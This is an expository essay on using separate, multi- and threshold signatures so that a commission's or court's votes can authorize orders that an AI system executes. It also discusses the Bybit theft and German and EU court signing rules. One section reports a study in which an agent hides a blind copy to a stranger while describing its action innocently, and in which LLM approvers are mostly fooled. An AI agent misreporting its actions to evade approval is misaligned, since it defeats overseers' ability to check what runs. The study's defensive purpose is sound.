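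The coordinator must also settle the list of signers before anyone answers, because the weights and binding factors depend on it. This suits a meeting where everyone is present, but it fits the SEC's practice of voting one after another much less well, since the coordinator would have to guess who was going to vote yes. If commissioner C unexpectedly declined on Thursday, A and B would have to redo the answers they gave on Monday. Separate signatures, by contrast, can arrive in any order over several days.

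Some threshold schemes are easier to use because they need little interaction between signers. Bellare, Crites and colleagues noted in 2022 that interest was converging on these schemes, and named FROST and BLS as the representative examples. With BLS, members can sign alone whenever they like.

### Combining the signatures of named members

BLS takes its name from Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, who published it in 2001. Each signer has a private number, such as a for commissioner A, and a public key aG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. To sign an order, A's device hashes the text to another point, H, and computes aH. If B does the same, anyone can add the two results:

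aH + bH = (a + b)H

The combined signature is valid for the sum of A's and B's public keys. The gate reads the list of signers, adds up their public keys from the roster and checks the signature once with a function called a pairing. The pairing confirms that the same hidden number links the signature and the combined key. Signers need no nonces or rounds of communication, and the signature can be as small as 48 bytes however many people sign.

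Adding public keys together can let one member forge a joint signature. Suppose A's public key is aG, and B chooses a secret number b and registers bG − aG as its own public key. The two keys add up to bG, so B can sign alone and make it look as though both signed. The usual defence is to make every member prove that it knows the private key matching its public key before that key goes on the roster, which B cannot do for bG − aG.

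MuSig2, by Jonas Nick, Tim Ruffing and Yannick Seurin, instead multiplies each public key by a hash of that key and the full list of keys, so B cannot choose a key that will cancel A's. It produces a normal Schnorr signature, which is attractive in Bitcoin, but it needs two rounds and fresh nonces, and everyone on the list has to sign.

A multisignature can handle the commission's decision rule. The members who take part jointly sign one participation statement, and those in favour jointly sign the vote. When A and B outvote C, the file contains two short signatures and two lists of five bits, 11100 for taking part and 11000 for voting yes. The gate can apply the same three conditions it would apply to separate signatures.

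### Who can be identified afterwards

An ordinary threshold signature does not show which members signed. Nothing in the pair (16, 10) shows that it came from Judges 1 and 2 rather than Judges 2 and 3. Bakhtina, Kvapil and colleagues (2024), who built a threshold signing system for organisations, acknowledge in *The Power of Many* that a threshold below the full membership removes non-repudiation, meaning that a signer can no longer be held to having signed, and that this could have legal consequences. Requiring every member to sign would identify all the signers, but few commissions could work that way.

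The coordinator can keep a log of who answered, though some schemes make such a log unreliable. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a known weakness in FROST2, a faster variant of FROST. An attacker can complete a signature from a request that names an honest member who never answered it. The attacker still needs the required number of signers, so a minority cannot seize the group's key this way, but an innocent commissioner could be blamed for an order. Connolly and colleagues recommend against the speed-up for a closely related reason. It removes the guarantee that the members who started a session are the ones who finished it.

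Wang and colleagues fix the weakness by making each device prove that its commitments are genuine. In their tests the improved scheme was 64–79% faster than FROST when devices did some of the work in advance. The original FROST can also reach the highest grade of protection against framing, but only if each member has an additional ordinary signing key. A commission whose members all have such keys might as well skip FROST and count their ordinary signatures.

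*Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Silvio Micali, Kazuo Ohta and Leonid Reyzin, 2001) describes a scheme in which any subgroup of a known group can sign, and anyone can verify from the signature exactly which members signed. The scheme leaves open how many members must sign, which suits a commission because ordinary software can check the verified list of signers against the legal requirements.

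Publishing the signers' names is not always acceptable. Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo proposed a compromise in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (TAPS, 2022). The public sees only that enough members signed, while someone with a secret tracing key can identify them. Their general construction encrypts an accountable signature so that only the holder of the tracing key can read it, and attaches a proof that the encrypted signature is valid and has enough signers. They considered this version inefficient and also gave faster ones based on Schnorr signatures.

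TAPS would let an inspector investigate a suspicious order without revealing every commissioner's vote to the public. But anyone who steals the tracing key can also read all past votes, and a president who controls the tracer could find out which commissioners to dismiss. The commission could reduce the risk by dividing the tracing key among several people outside the government. TAPS also does not solve the problem of counting a dissenter who attends.

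The three basic methods compare as follows:

| | Separate signatures | Multisignature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can identify the signers | Anyone with the roster | Anyone with the roster | Nobody, from the signature alone |
| Rules the gate can apply | Any rule a program can state | Any rule a program can state | One rule, fixed in the key shares |
| When a member leaves | Change the roster | Change the roster | Reshare the key |
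| If a thief steals one key or share | One false vote | One false vote | No signature, if t is at least 2 |
| If a thief steals enough of them | Forged order points to the stolen keys | Forged order points to the stolen keys | Forged order points to nobody |

The key shares can enforce rules other than a simple count of signers. For Britain's double lock, a dealer could split the key into two numbers that add up to it and give the first to every minister and the second to every Judicial Commissioner, so that signing requires one person from each group. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) allows submissions with such rules as long as the rules are monotone, which excludes the example commission's rule.

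### Nine judges and 576 bytes

Multisignatures and threshold signatures would save little space in a court order, although compactness is their usual selling point. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, so nine separate signatures from a full Supreme Court take 576 bytes. A single threshold signature would save 512 bytes.

Signatures that can resist quantum computers are larger. ML-DSA, the main new American standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes at its smallest setting, ML-DSA-44. Signatures from nine judges would take about 22 kilobytes, or about 44 kilobytes if each judge signed both a participation statement and a vote. Even the larger total is smaller than many photographs on a news website, and it makes no practical difference to an AI system that can read a long court judgment.

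The saving matters when there are a huge number of signers. A million Ed25519 signatures take 64 megabytes. Ethereum, a blockchain with hundreds of thousands of signing parties, uses BLS to combine their signatures.

### When a single group key is useful

A better reason for wanting a threshold signature is that outsiders need to store only one public key, which can stay the same through resharing when members change. If a hundred banks check the commission's orders, each needs to install the key only once. With separate signatures, every bank needs an up-to-date roster, and a bank using last month's could reject a valid order or accept one signed by a former member.

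An ordinary threshold signature also suits bodies that keep individual votes confidential, because it reveals nothing about those votes to the public. The coordinator and probably the other signers will still know who took part.

Older equipment can also make a group key necessary. The gate in front of the AI system is new, so its designers can easily make it accept several signatures, but an order may also have to pass through older machines. A payment system built years ago, for example, may accept only one standard signature from one key.

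The prototype from Bakhtina and colleagues is an example of this last case. They worked with X-Road, a system that organisations use to exchange official data, and imagined a hospital requesting records from a health agency. Normally one server signs for the hospital. They split the key into five shares, one each for the hospital's information system, the server and three groups of staff (doctors, receptionists and interns), and required three to sign. The health agency's software did not have to change, because the result was a normal RSA signature.

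A request and its reply took 276 milliseconds on average over 1,000 requests, compared with 82 with an ordinary software key and 260 with a common security chip. All the components ran on one computer and signed automatically, so the test shows that the computation is fast but does not measure how long five people would take to read an order and agree to it.

The prototype also shows how easily a threshold can fail to enforce the intended rule. Bakhtina and colleagues wanted the information system, the server and an employee all to take part in every signature. But with a 3-of-5 threshold, the doctors', receptionists' and interns' shares are enough to sign without the system or the server. Only the signing software enforces the intended rule, so somebody who stole the three staff shares could sign with different software. They also describe nested groups, which could build such a requirement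 into the shares. Because everyone in the same role has the same share, the hospital can trace a request to "a doctor" but not to a particular doctor.

A commission that needs one group key could count the votes first and apply the group signature afterwards. Members would sign their participation statements and votes separately. Each member's device would then run the participation test on the complete file. If the test passed, the device would use its key share to help sign, even if its owner had voted no or been absent. With a 3-of-5 threshold, the final signature would mean that three devices had confirmed a lawful decision, so a 2–1 vote could still produce a group signature.

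This seems the most sensible use of threshold signing for the example commission, but it has drawbacks. A thief who controlled three devices could skip the test and sign anything. Some commissioners might also dislike having their devices help seal an order they opposed, although the order legally belongs to the whole commission. If no outside system needs the group key, the extra step is not worth adding.

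### Attackers who choose whom to corrupt

Most security proofs for threshold schemes assume that the attacker chooses which signers to compromise before the protocol begins. A real attacker might watch several signing sessions before deciding whose laptop to break into. Cryptographers call security against such an attacker "adaptive security", and it has been difficult to prove for FROST.

Crites, Katz and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Adaptive Security of FROST* that FROST is secure against an attacker who chooses which signers to corrupt as the protocol runs, if the attacker corrupts no more than about half of the signing threshold. This proof uses the same assumptions as earlier proofs for attackers who choose their victims in advance. Above half, they proved security for some group sizes without a new assumption, and for others only if a newly defined mathematical problem is hard.

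*A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) describes an attacker who builds most of a forgery from the members' public key shares, then solves a search problem to find out which members to corrupt. If that problem is easy, the attack works on every version of FROST, but no efficient way to solve it is known. *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites, 2026) emphasises that a scheme without a proof is not necessarily broken, but that a failure could be catastrophic.

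The debate over adaptive attacks, in which the attacker chooses victims as the attack proceeds, is important for networks with hundreds of signers but should hardly influence a court's choice. An attacker on a 3-of-5 scheme can corrupt at most two members without reaching the threshold, and there are only ten possible pairs. An attacker who had to choose in advance could pick a pair at random and be right at least one time in ten, so adaptive choice can improve the chance of a forgery by at most a factor of ten. For a 5-of-9 scheme there are 126 possible groups of four, so the factor is at most 126. Neither factor matters much when breaking the scheme should take around 2¹²⁸ steps.

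Newer schemes avoid the uncertain assumption. Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues (2025) introduced FaFROST, which keeps FROST's two rounds and has a full proof of adaptive security in an idealised model of attackers. *Adaptively-Secure Three Round Threshold Schnorr from DL* (2026) aims for adaptive security from the basic assumption behind Schnorr signatures, but adds a third round. Crites noted that one workaround, a different form of public key share, typically makes it impossible to identify a misbehaving signer without extra proofs. A commission would probably benefit more from knowing whose device had failed than from this workaround.

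### Quantum computers and the NIST call

Ed25519, FROST, MuSig2 and BLS would all be insecure against a large quantum computer. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035, though organisations may still combine one with a quantum-resistant signature. Anyone with such a computer in 2040 could forge convincing orders dated 2027. The forgeries would come too late to freeze a bank in 2027, but they could undermine the archive.

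Switching to ML-DSA is fairly simple with separate signatures. Each member gets an ML-DSA key, the roster lists it, and the gate uses the standard ML-DSA check. Threshold signing is harder. ML-DSA's basic formula, z = y + c·s₁, looks like Schnorr's, with lists of numbers in place of single ones. But the signer must throw away any result that fails certain size checks, since publishing it could leak information about the key, and then start again with a new y.

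*TALUS* (2026), a proposal for threshold ML-DSA, calculates that one of the signing checks succeeds for about 31.7% of nonces at the middle security setting, so finding a usable nonce takes a little over three tries on average. A single computer can repeat the calculation almost instantly. When a group signs, no single device holds the secret used in the check, so the devices have to perform it jointly, which normally takes several rounds of messages. Under *TALUS*, the devices do this work before the order arrives.

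An older approach hides the secret parts under large amounts of random noise. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) puts the resulting signatures at about 17 kilobytes, in a format that standard verifiers reject. Seven separate ML-DSA-44 signatures together are just as large, so a seven-member court would save no space and would also need special software.

NIST's threshold call should eventually make these choices easier. NIST received 26 proposals in January 2026, ten in the second preview round and 24 in the third, for a total of 60. They include FROST, FaFROST, a threshold form of BLS, and three threshold ML-DSA schemes named Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. Patents or pending patents may apply to Mithril and TALUS, according to their teams, and a public body would want to check this.

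These previews are plans for submissions, and the complete packages must include a specification, open-source code and performance tests. Brandão and Peralta's original timetable set the deadline for the packages as October 19, 2026, but in late November NIST had still not confirmed the dates. Its first report on the submissions is due around 2027. In its call, NIST requires a proof of security against members who actively cheat. It has a "strong preference" for a proof of security against adaptive attackers, but accepts a reasoned technical discussion instead. A commission buying a system now can use an existing standard for separate ML-DSA signatures, but would have to choose a threshold version before this public review has properly begun.

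### Faults in the software

Threshold schemes give programmers more chances to make mistakes. Over the past several years, researchers have found serious flaws in cryptocurrency companies' threshold signing software, mostly in software for ECDSA, an older signature type. Some programs left out checks that the security proofs relied on. In the worst cases, one dishonest participant could recover the entire key, which the scheme was supposed to prevent.

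Separate signing can also have programming errors, but its standard libraries are simpler and have been used far more. A flaw in one member's signing device would usually expose only that member's key.

There appears to be no published attack from 2026 that breaks correctly implemented Ed25519, FROST or ML-DSA on ordinary computers. But researchers made it considerably easier to extract an ML-DSA key from a device that leaks small pieces of its temporary secrets while signing. These attacks need many leaky signatures, so they threaten a busy server more than a commissioner who signs a few orders a month. They are still a good reason to buy well-tested signing devices and prevent other people from handling them.

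## Fixing the text that members sign

A signing device works on bytes, so somebody has to turn the commission's decision into one exact message before anyone signs. If the five commissioners each sign their own wording, no single order has all five signatures. Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, a draft posted with the internet's main standards body, proposes that every approver sign the same hash of the action and that signatures on any other hash not count.

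### What the order contains

Imagine that the commission wants to stop a fictional Alder Bank from paying money out for a day, while still letting it pay its staff. The order could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuing body | Financial Commission |
| Case number | 2026-114 |
| Clause 1 | Hold outgoing payments: bank 40417, all accounts |
| Clause 2 | Release wage payments: bank 40417, at most 500,000 cents per employee and 200,000,000 cents in total |
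| Limits | No reversal of completed payments, no action against any other bank |
| Start | 7 December 2026, 18:00 UTC |
| Expiry | 8 December 2026, 18:00 UTC |
| One-time number | 83051746629 |
| Decision rule | Version 7 |
| Action definitions | Version 12 |
| Hash of reasons | 64 characters, beginning 5b1e |

The one-time number prevents anyone from reusing an order. If the commission lifts the freeze at midnight, someone with a copy of the original order could otherwise resubmit it an hour later, while the order is unexpired and its signatures are still valid. The gate keeps a list of the numbers it has accepted and rejects any repeat. It can delete a number once the order expires, because it would then reject any copy as expired. The case number cannot replace the one-time number because one case may produce several orders.

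Without a start time, whoever holds the signed file could choose when the freeze begins. The expiry means that the freeze ends if the commission later ties on renewing it.

The order names a version of the decision rule because members may have voted under a quorum that has since changed. In Schrock's proposal, a signature collected under one version of the approval policy cannot be counted under another. The gate also has to get the policy from its own trusted source, because otherwise a forger could attach an old, lenient version to the file.

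The hash of the reasons ties the order to one document, which can be long or confidential, without putting that document into the gate. If the reasons are short and predictable, an outsider could guess the wording and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the commission should add a long random string to the document before hashing it. If a body has to act before it has written its reasons, the field can record that they will follow.

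The amounts are in whole cents because two programs can write the same decimal number in different ways, which changes the hash. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined a Microsoft toolkit for approving AI actions and found that three of five sample decimals would hash differently in a verifier written in another programming language. Whole numbers avoid this fault, which blocks good orders but does not let bad ones through.

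### Prose or parameters

Left to themselves, commissioners would probably write something like "Alder Bank shall make no payments until tomorrow evening, except those needed to pay its staff." They can debate that sentence, and a court can review it. It also covers situations that nobody listed. If the bank pays its staff through a payroll company, an AI system can infer from the sentence that the transfer to that company should go through, whereas a rule that allows only payments labelled as wages would block it.

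But the AI system then decides what the order means, and the gate cannot check its interpretation. The signatures prove only which sentence the commission adopted. The same sentence might produce a different result after the next software update, and the bank's owners would have a strong motive to disguise their own withdrawals as staff pay.

Parameters remove most of this discretion, because ordinary software can compare each action with the order item by item. But commissioners cannot easily read them. If a clerk types 40471 instead of 40417, five conscientious commissioners could freeze the wrong bank. Even when the parameters are correct, the effect of an instruction to "hold" payments depends on the payment software. One release might hold card purchases and the next might not, so the sample order names a version of the action definitions.

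Members can sign one message that contains both a sentence for them to read and parameters for the gate to check, but the two can contradict each other. For routine orders, software can generate the sentence from the parameters with a fixed template and look up the bank's name in an official register. If someone mistyped the bank's number, every member would then see the wrong name and could notice the error.

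Somebody will still have to write the prose of unusual orders by hand, and the commission has to decide beforehand what happens if that prose conflicts with the parameters. One option is for the AI system to act only where the two agree and refer everything else back to the commissioners. Under a freeze order, however, that would let disputed payments leave the bank while the commissioners decide.

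### Adopting the words as well as the idea

Members may be tempted to agree on the substance and let staff write out the parameters afterwards. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with a similar shortcut in *Commission of the European Communities v BASF AG* (1994). In December 1988 the European Commission found that a group of plastics producers had run a price cartel, and fined them. The commissioners adopted the decision in English, French and German, and left the Dutch and Italian texts to the competition commissioner.

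The companies suspected that somebody had changed the text after the vote, partly because the typography suggested insertions. A lower court ordered the Commission to produce its documents and found that the companies were right. People who were not commissioners had added a paragraph to the reasons and deleted a reference to one company's parent group from the operative part, the part of a decision that has legal effect.

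The Court of Justice held that the commissioners must adopt the written text themselves, because their intention cannot be separated from it, and that staff may afterwards correct only spelling and grammar. It rejected the Commission's argument that the college decides the principle, while drafting, translating and finalizing merely carry it out.

The Court annulled the decision on the narrower ground that the Commission's president and executive secretary had not authenticated it. The Commission's rules required them to authenticate each adopted text by signing it in every binding language. The Commission called this an archival formality that had fallen out of use. A party in a later case before the Court of Justice cited press reports that the Commission had authenticated no decision for 25 years. But the Court considered authentication essential, because it lets people check that the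 published text is the one the college adopted.

The flaw delayed the Commission by more than five years but did not end the case. Six weeks after the ruling, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 July 1994* (1994) again found that BASF and eleven other companies had broken the competition rules, this time with authentic texts in all five languages.

The reasoning in *BASF* fits AI orders well. The parameters are effectively another language version of the order, and the one the machine follows. A technician who writes them after the vote is in the same position as the commissioner who was left to adopt the Dutch and Italian texts. However, the judgment does not bind a financial regulator elsewhere, and the Court accepted that a college can delegate simple management measures, such as ordering a company to submit to an investigation.

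Signing the complete order is stricter than the Court's rule, since even correcting a comma requires new signatures. This strictness seems right for parameters, because changing one digit can freeze a different bank.

The gate must also run the same order it checked. Kodathala and colleagues audited software frameworks that pause AI agents for approval. In four of the eight cases they could measure, somebody could change the action between approval and execution.

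### When members agree on only part of an order

The two clauses of the sample order might divide the commission. A and B want a complete freeze. C wants a freeze that spares wages. D and E oppose any freeze, but want the staff paid if there is one.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1: hold payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Passes 3–2 |
| Clause 2: release wages | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes 3–2 |

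Each clause has a majority, but only C agrees with the whole text. If a signature means agreement with everything, the gate receives one signature out of five and refuses the order. Staff could get the order approved by deleting clause 2, since A and B would then sign and C might too, reluctantly. But that would block the wages that three members had voted to release.

The members need to vote on each clause separately, but each member can sign a single ballot for all the clauses. A's ballot, for example, contains the hash of the complete order, a yes for clause 1 and a no for clause 2. The gate then runs the participation test on each clause, using the same set of participants each time but only the yes votes for that clause. A multisignature requires everyone to sign the same message, so the members would have to make one for each clause.

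Putting the hash of the complete order on every ballot stops anyone from transferring A's yes vote to a version without clause 2. The gate also has to wait for the results on both clauses, because if it acted as soon as clause 1 passed, it would stop the wages in the meantime.

The sequence of the votes can matter too. C might support the freeze only if the staff are paid, and would then need to know the result on clause 2 before voting on clause 1. A final vote on the finished text would also solve this, but it can undo the earlier votes. If A and B would rather have no freeze than one with an exception, only C votes for the finished text, and it fails. The body's own rules should determine whether there is a final vote, and a programmer should not add one as a precaution.

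Judges can likewise agree on a result and disagree about the reasons. In American courts, a judge may support the judgment without joining the opinion that explains it, or may join all but one part of the opinion. The majority can change from part to part. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), five Supreme Court justices held that a confession was coerced. A different majority of five held that admitting a coerced confession can be harmless error, and a third majority of five held that it was not harmless in this case.

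Suppose three judges review the Alder Bank freeze. Judge 1 would lift it because the bank received no notice, Judge 2 would lift it because the bank is solvent, and Judge 3 would keep it. The freeze ends by two votes to one, although neither reason has a majority. If the ballot tied the result to a single hash of reasons, one of the two majority judges could not sign honestly. The court's ballot should therefore record each judge's vote on the result separately from the parts of each opinion that the judge joins. The gate needs to count only the votes on the result. An AI system that later consults the opinions for guidance should not treat either reason as the panel's view.

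The European Commission has less freedom to divide its decisions. In *BASF*, the Court of Justice called the operative part and the reasons "an indivisible whole" that the college must adopt together. In a body bound by that rule, each vote must cover the hashes of both the operative part and the reasons.

### A theft with valid signatures

A precise text does not protect members if their screens show a different one. On 21 February 2025, Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, was making a routine transfer between two of its own accounts. In a New York Times interview that appears in the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), chief executive Ben Zhou said that he and two other executives had to sign the transfer. *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), an analysis by the software company Curvegrid, confirms that the transaction carried valid signatures from three of six authorized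 signers.

The three had unknowingly signed control of the account over to thieves. In its statement that day, Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives about the same sum and blames North Korea.

Bybit reported that the attackers had gained access to the systems behind its signing software, which another company supplied, and had deceived the signers. The attackers did not have to break the signature scheme or steal a signer's key. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said that he signed last, that everyone had seen the correct address on the screen, and that he had not checked the data on his separate hardware device. Requiring a fourth or fifth signature might well have made no difference, because all the signers relied on the same display. A threshold signature would have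 had the same weakness.

### Approving exactly what will run

An October 2026 study by Kodathala and colleagues sets two conditions for an approval to protect an AI agent's action. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already contain a version of the second condition, since the code a customer enters for a remote payment must be tied to the amount and payee the customer was shown. The approver also needs an accurate view of the action, because the Bybit signatures did commit to the transaction that ran, but the signers had been shown a different one.

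The researchers tested how much it matters what an approver sees. They gave 15 language models, acting as automated approvers, 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. In one version, the models read the agent's own description of what it was about to do. In the other, they read a card that trusted software had generated from the actual instruction. In one harmful request, the agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss but added a hidden copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved this from the agent's description and refused it from the card. Across all the harmful requests, the models caught 30% from the descriptions and 98% from the cards.

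The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card. Most of those refusals were responses to the placeholder text that the researchers had used for the message bodies, which was a flaw in the experiment. Without those refusals, the figure would have been 2%.

For the commission, a staff summary plays the same role as the agent's description, especially if the AI system that will carry out the freeze also drafted it. Putting the summary next to the real order may not be enough. In simulations of an approver who believes whatever the agent writes, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with both the trusted card and the agent's explanation on the screen, and 5% of the time without the explanation. Removing the explanation hardly helped the 15 language models. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether a busy commissioner would act more like the simulated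 approver or the language models. Still, keeping the summary on a separate page takes almost no effort.

In the experiments, a second device had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. But the attacker was never able to tamper with that computer's display, so the experiments could not have detected the second device's main benefit. Bybit is better evidence on this point.

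### Giving every member the real order

Each member's signing device should have its own screen and build the display from the bytes it is about to sign. A passkey, the kind of sign-in key many phones now hold, is not enough, because it signs without displaying the content, so the member must rely on a web page to see it. The device should also show the whole order. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, showing only the payee and amount let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% for the full card.

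Buying devices from several suppliers gives limited protection. With two suppliers, one of them equips at least three of the five commissioners, enough to carry any vote. With three, no supplier need equip more than two commissioners, but two votes are still enough when only three members attend.

Adding the order's hash to the participation statements gives much better protection, because attackers would have to deceive every participant. Suppose they trick A and B into signing a false order while C's device works properly. The gate requires C's statement even if C votes no, and that statement will contain a different hash, so the gate will reject the order. The text must be final before members sign these statements, and they must sign again after any amendment.

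After the Bybit theft, Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* advised signers to check the raw data, not only the display. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reported that Hasu, a strategist at the research firm Flashbots, saw no excuse for failing to verify the message when moving more than $1 billion. Few commissioners could check raw data by eye, but a second computer that does not use the signing software can recompute the hash from the text the member has read.

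The computers should compare all 64 characters of the hash. Reading the first eight aloud at the meeting is not enough, because a dishonest drafter could prepare about 65,000 copies of a harmless order and 65,000 of a harmful one, changing only the one-time number in each copy, and have a good chance of finding a harmless and a harmful copy whose first eight characters match. An ordinary laptop could do this in under a second.

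Schrock warns that whoever organizes the signing could show members different versions, and each signature would still be valid. Every member should therefore receive a reading copy made from the same bytes, with the full hash printed on it, and keep it after the vote. When the court in the *BASF* litigation asked for the original decision, the Commission could offer only minutes, three drafts and a sheet of modifications, and explained that the adopted text could be found by reading them all together.

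## Recording dissents, abstentions and recusals

Once all five commissioners have the same text, a yes vote is easy to record, but other outcomes take more care. One member may oppose the freeze, another may have no view, a third may own shares in Alder Bank, and the invitation to a fourth may have gone to an old address. If the file contains only yes votes, a reader can't tell these four cases apart.

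### What a missing signature can mean

The table below compares these four cases in two situations. In the first, A and B vote yes, D and E know about the meeting but stay away, and C's yes vote is missing. In the second, A and B vote yes, C votes no, E knows about the meeting but stays away, and D's yes vote is missing.

| Reason for the missing yes vote | First situation (C) | Second situation (D) |
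|---|---|---|
| Voted no | Passes, 2 of 3 | Fails, 2 of 4 |
| Abstained | Passes, 2 of 3 | Fails, 2 of 4 |
| Recused | Fails, no quorum | Passes, 2 of 3 |
| Never told | Fails, no quorum | 2 of 3, but possibly invalid |

An abstention has the same effect as a no vote here because the commission needs a majority of everyone taking part. Many bodies need only a majority of the votes cast for or against, and there D's abstention would let the order pass 2–1. A recusal can hurt the order, as when C's withdrawal leaves the commission without a quorum, or help it, as when D's withdrawal breaks a tie.

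To tell the cases apart, the gate needs a signed statement for each. As before, P stands for the members taking part and Y for those voting yes.

| Statement | Who signs it | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Vote against | The member | In P, not in Y |
| Abstention | The member | In P, not in Y |
| Recusal | The member, or whoever has the power to exclude the member | Out of P and Y for this case |
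| Notice of the meeting | The commission's secretary, with a receipt from the member | None, but the gate refuses the order if a member entitled to vote got no notice |

Dissents and abstentions are ballots and carry the hash of the order. They also protect the member who casts them. Directors of a Delaware company, for example, can escape liability for an unlawful dividend by having their dissent recorded.

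If C signs in when the meeting opens but never sends a ballot, the gate can treat C as abstaining, because requiring a ballot would let C block the order by doing nothing.

The fourth case is the awkward one, because a member who never heard about the meeting cannot sign a statement about it at the time. A missing receipt is weak evidence that she was not notified, since a member who wants to avoid a meeting can switch off her phone. The secretary therefore also needs independent proof of delivery, such as a courier's signed record.

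### Signatures from judges who lost the vote

Under section 315 of Germany's code of civil procedure (English translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection), all the judges who took part in a decision sign the judgment, including any who were in the minority. A judge's signature therefore doesn't record agreement, unlike a signature on a yes ballot.

*Tatbestandsberichtigung nach Wechsel des Einzelrichters zur Staatsanwaltschaft* (2025), a ruling from Munich's higher regional court (OLG München), gives two purposes for the signature requirement. Signing makes the panel check that the written text matches its decision, and it shows outsiders that it does. Lay judges must also sign labour appeal judgments. The Bundesarbeitsgericht (2021), Germany's highest labour court, accepts a full handwritten surname if the writing is distinctive enough to identify the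 signer.

Section 130b requires the judges responsible for an electronic judgment to add their names at the end and attach a qualified electronic signature, the strictest grade in EU law, which needs a certified signing device. A German panel therefore already uses separate signatures, and one group signature that names nobody would almost certainly not satisfy the rule.

A 2-of-3 threshold suits American appeals panels but would be wrong for a three-member panel at the German patent office. *Bewegungstrainingsgerät mit einer Kurbel* (2013), a ruling by Germany's federal patent court (Bundespatentgericht), concerned such a panel's revocation of a patent on an exercise machine with a crank. Only two members had signed the electronic decision. The court doubted whether the document was a decision or only a draft. Even if it was a decision, two signatures did not show that a properly composed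 panel of three had made it.

The document also said that the decision was made at a hearing, then reported that the hearing had not taken place. It ended with a notice that it was electronically signed and valid without a signature, so the patent owner could not safely ignore it. The court sent the case back to the patent office and refunded his appeal fee.

A judgment can sometimes stand despite a missing signature. In OLG Frankfurt am Main's *Urteil vom 05.08.2022* (2022), an order transferring a case from a panel to a single judge lacked a signature that could no longer be added. The appeal court treated this as a breach of the constitutional right to be heard by the lawful judge. But it held that the breach alone did not justify sending the case back, and it dismissed the appeal.

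A gate should reject a file with a missing signature and request the signature, because it has to accept or reject the file before the payments stop, while an appeal court can work out months later how much the omission mattered. German court registries already follow a similar rule for paper judgments. They may not issue copies for enforcement until the judges have pronounced and signed the judgment.

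In Germany, if a judge cannot sign, the presiding judge notes this at the bottom of the judgment and gives the reason. If the presiding judge cannot sign either, the most senior of the other judges writes the note. According to OLG München, a judge who has moved to another court in the same state still has to sign. A gate for a German panel would need a signature or a signed note for every judge named in the judgment.

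In the Munich case, the appeal court also distinguished confirming an old decision from making a new one. A party wanted to correct the facts stated in a judgment, but the single judge who wrote it had since moved to the prosecutor's office. The court reasoned that the move would not necessarily have stopped him from signing his old judgment, but it did stop him from ruling on the correction, which was a new decision. A former commissioner's key could likewise remain valid for confirming the text of past orders but not for approving new ones.

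Other courts need fewer signatures. Under the Austrian rule reproduced in Jusline's *§ 418 ZPO*, only the presiding judge signs the court's written judgment. In American federal appeals courts, the clerk signs the judgment. An AI system that counted these signatures as votes would refuse nearly every valid judgment from these courts.

### Published votes and secret votes

The US Supreme Court normally publishes how each justice voted in the cases it hears in full. Separate signatures with a ballot for each justice fit this practice well, because the file reveals only what the court would publish anyway.

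The EU's Court of Justice keeps its deliberations secret and publishes neither dissents nor vote counts. An odd number of judges must decide each case, which prevents ties. The judgment names all the judges who took part, and they all sign the original, however they voted.

Signed ballots would be a bad idea for this court, even if they were kept in a locked archive. A judge could use a copy of her ballot to prove to her government how she had voted, and the government could demand one. A show of hands leaves no such proof. TAPS hides the signers from everyone except the holder of a tracing key, who could still look up the votes.

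The judges would do better to vote as they do now and then all sign one statement that the text is the court's judgment. Since everyone signs the same message, a multisignature works well. The gate would check that the signers are exactly the judges named and that there are enough of them. An ordinary threshold signature would also hide who took part, but the court already publishes those names.

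Under this arrangement, the gate could not check the majority itself. However, a false judgment from a chamber of five would need all five signatures, so one honest judge could stop it. With yes ballots, three dishonest judges could issue one. The drawback of requiring all five signatures is that one dishonest judge could also hold up a true judgment.

Germany's Constitutional Court may state the vote count in a judgment and publish dissenting opinions, while judges on the ordinary courts must keep their votes secret even after leaving office. A court that publishes only the count could put "by five votes to three" in the text and have all eight judges sign it.

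### Who decides on a recusal

The *German Code of Civil Procedure* has separate sections for judges whom the law disqualifies, judges whom a party challenges and judges who report a possible conflict themselves. A judge who is married to one of the parties is automatically disqualified. If a party alleges bias, the court rules on the challenge without the judge concerned. At the US Supreme Court, by contrast, each justice decides whether to withdraw.

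Whoever decides on a recusal has to sign the recusal statement. A commissioner who withdraws voluntarily can sign her own. One who disputes that she has a conflict of interest will probably refuse to sign, so the gate must accept a statement from somebody else, and that person gains the power to remove votes.

The other commissioners are a poor choice to decide disputed recusals. Suppose A and B want the freeze, C and D oppose it, and E is away. The freeze would fail on a 2–2 tie. A and B then accuse D of a conflict of interest. D cannot vote on the accusation, so A and B win that vote 2–1, and then win the vote on the freeze 2–1 without D. Every signature is valid and the count is correct. An outside judge or ethics official should decide instead, preferably before anyone knows how the members will vote.

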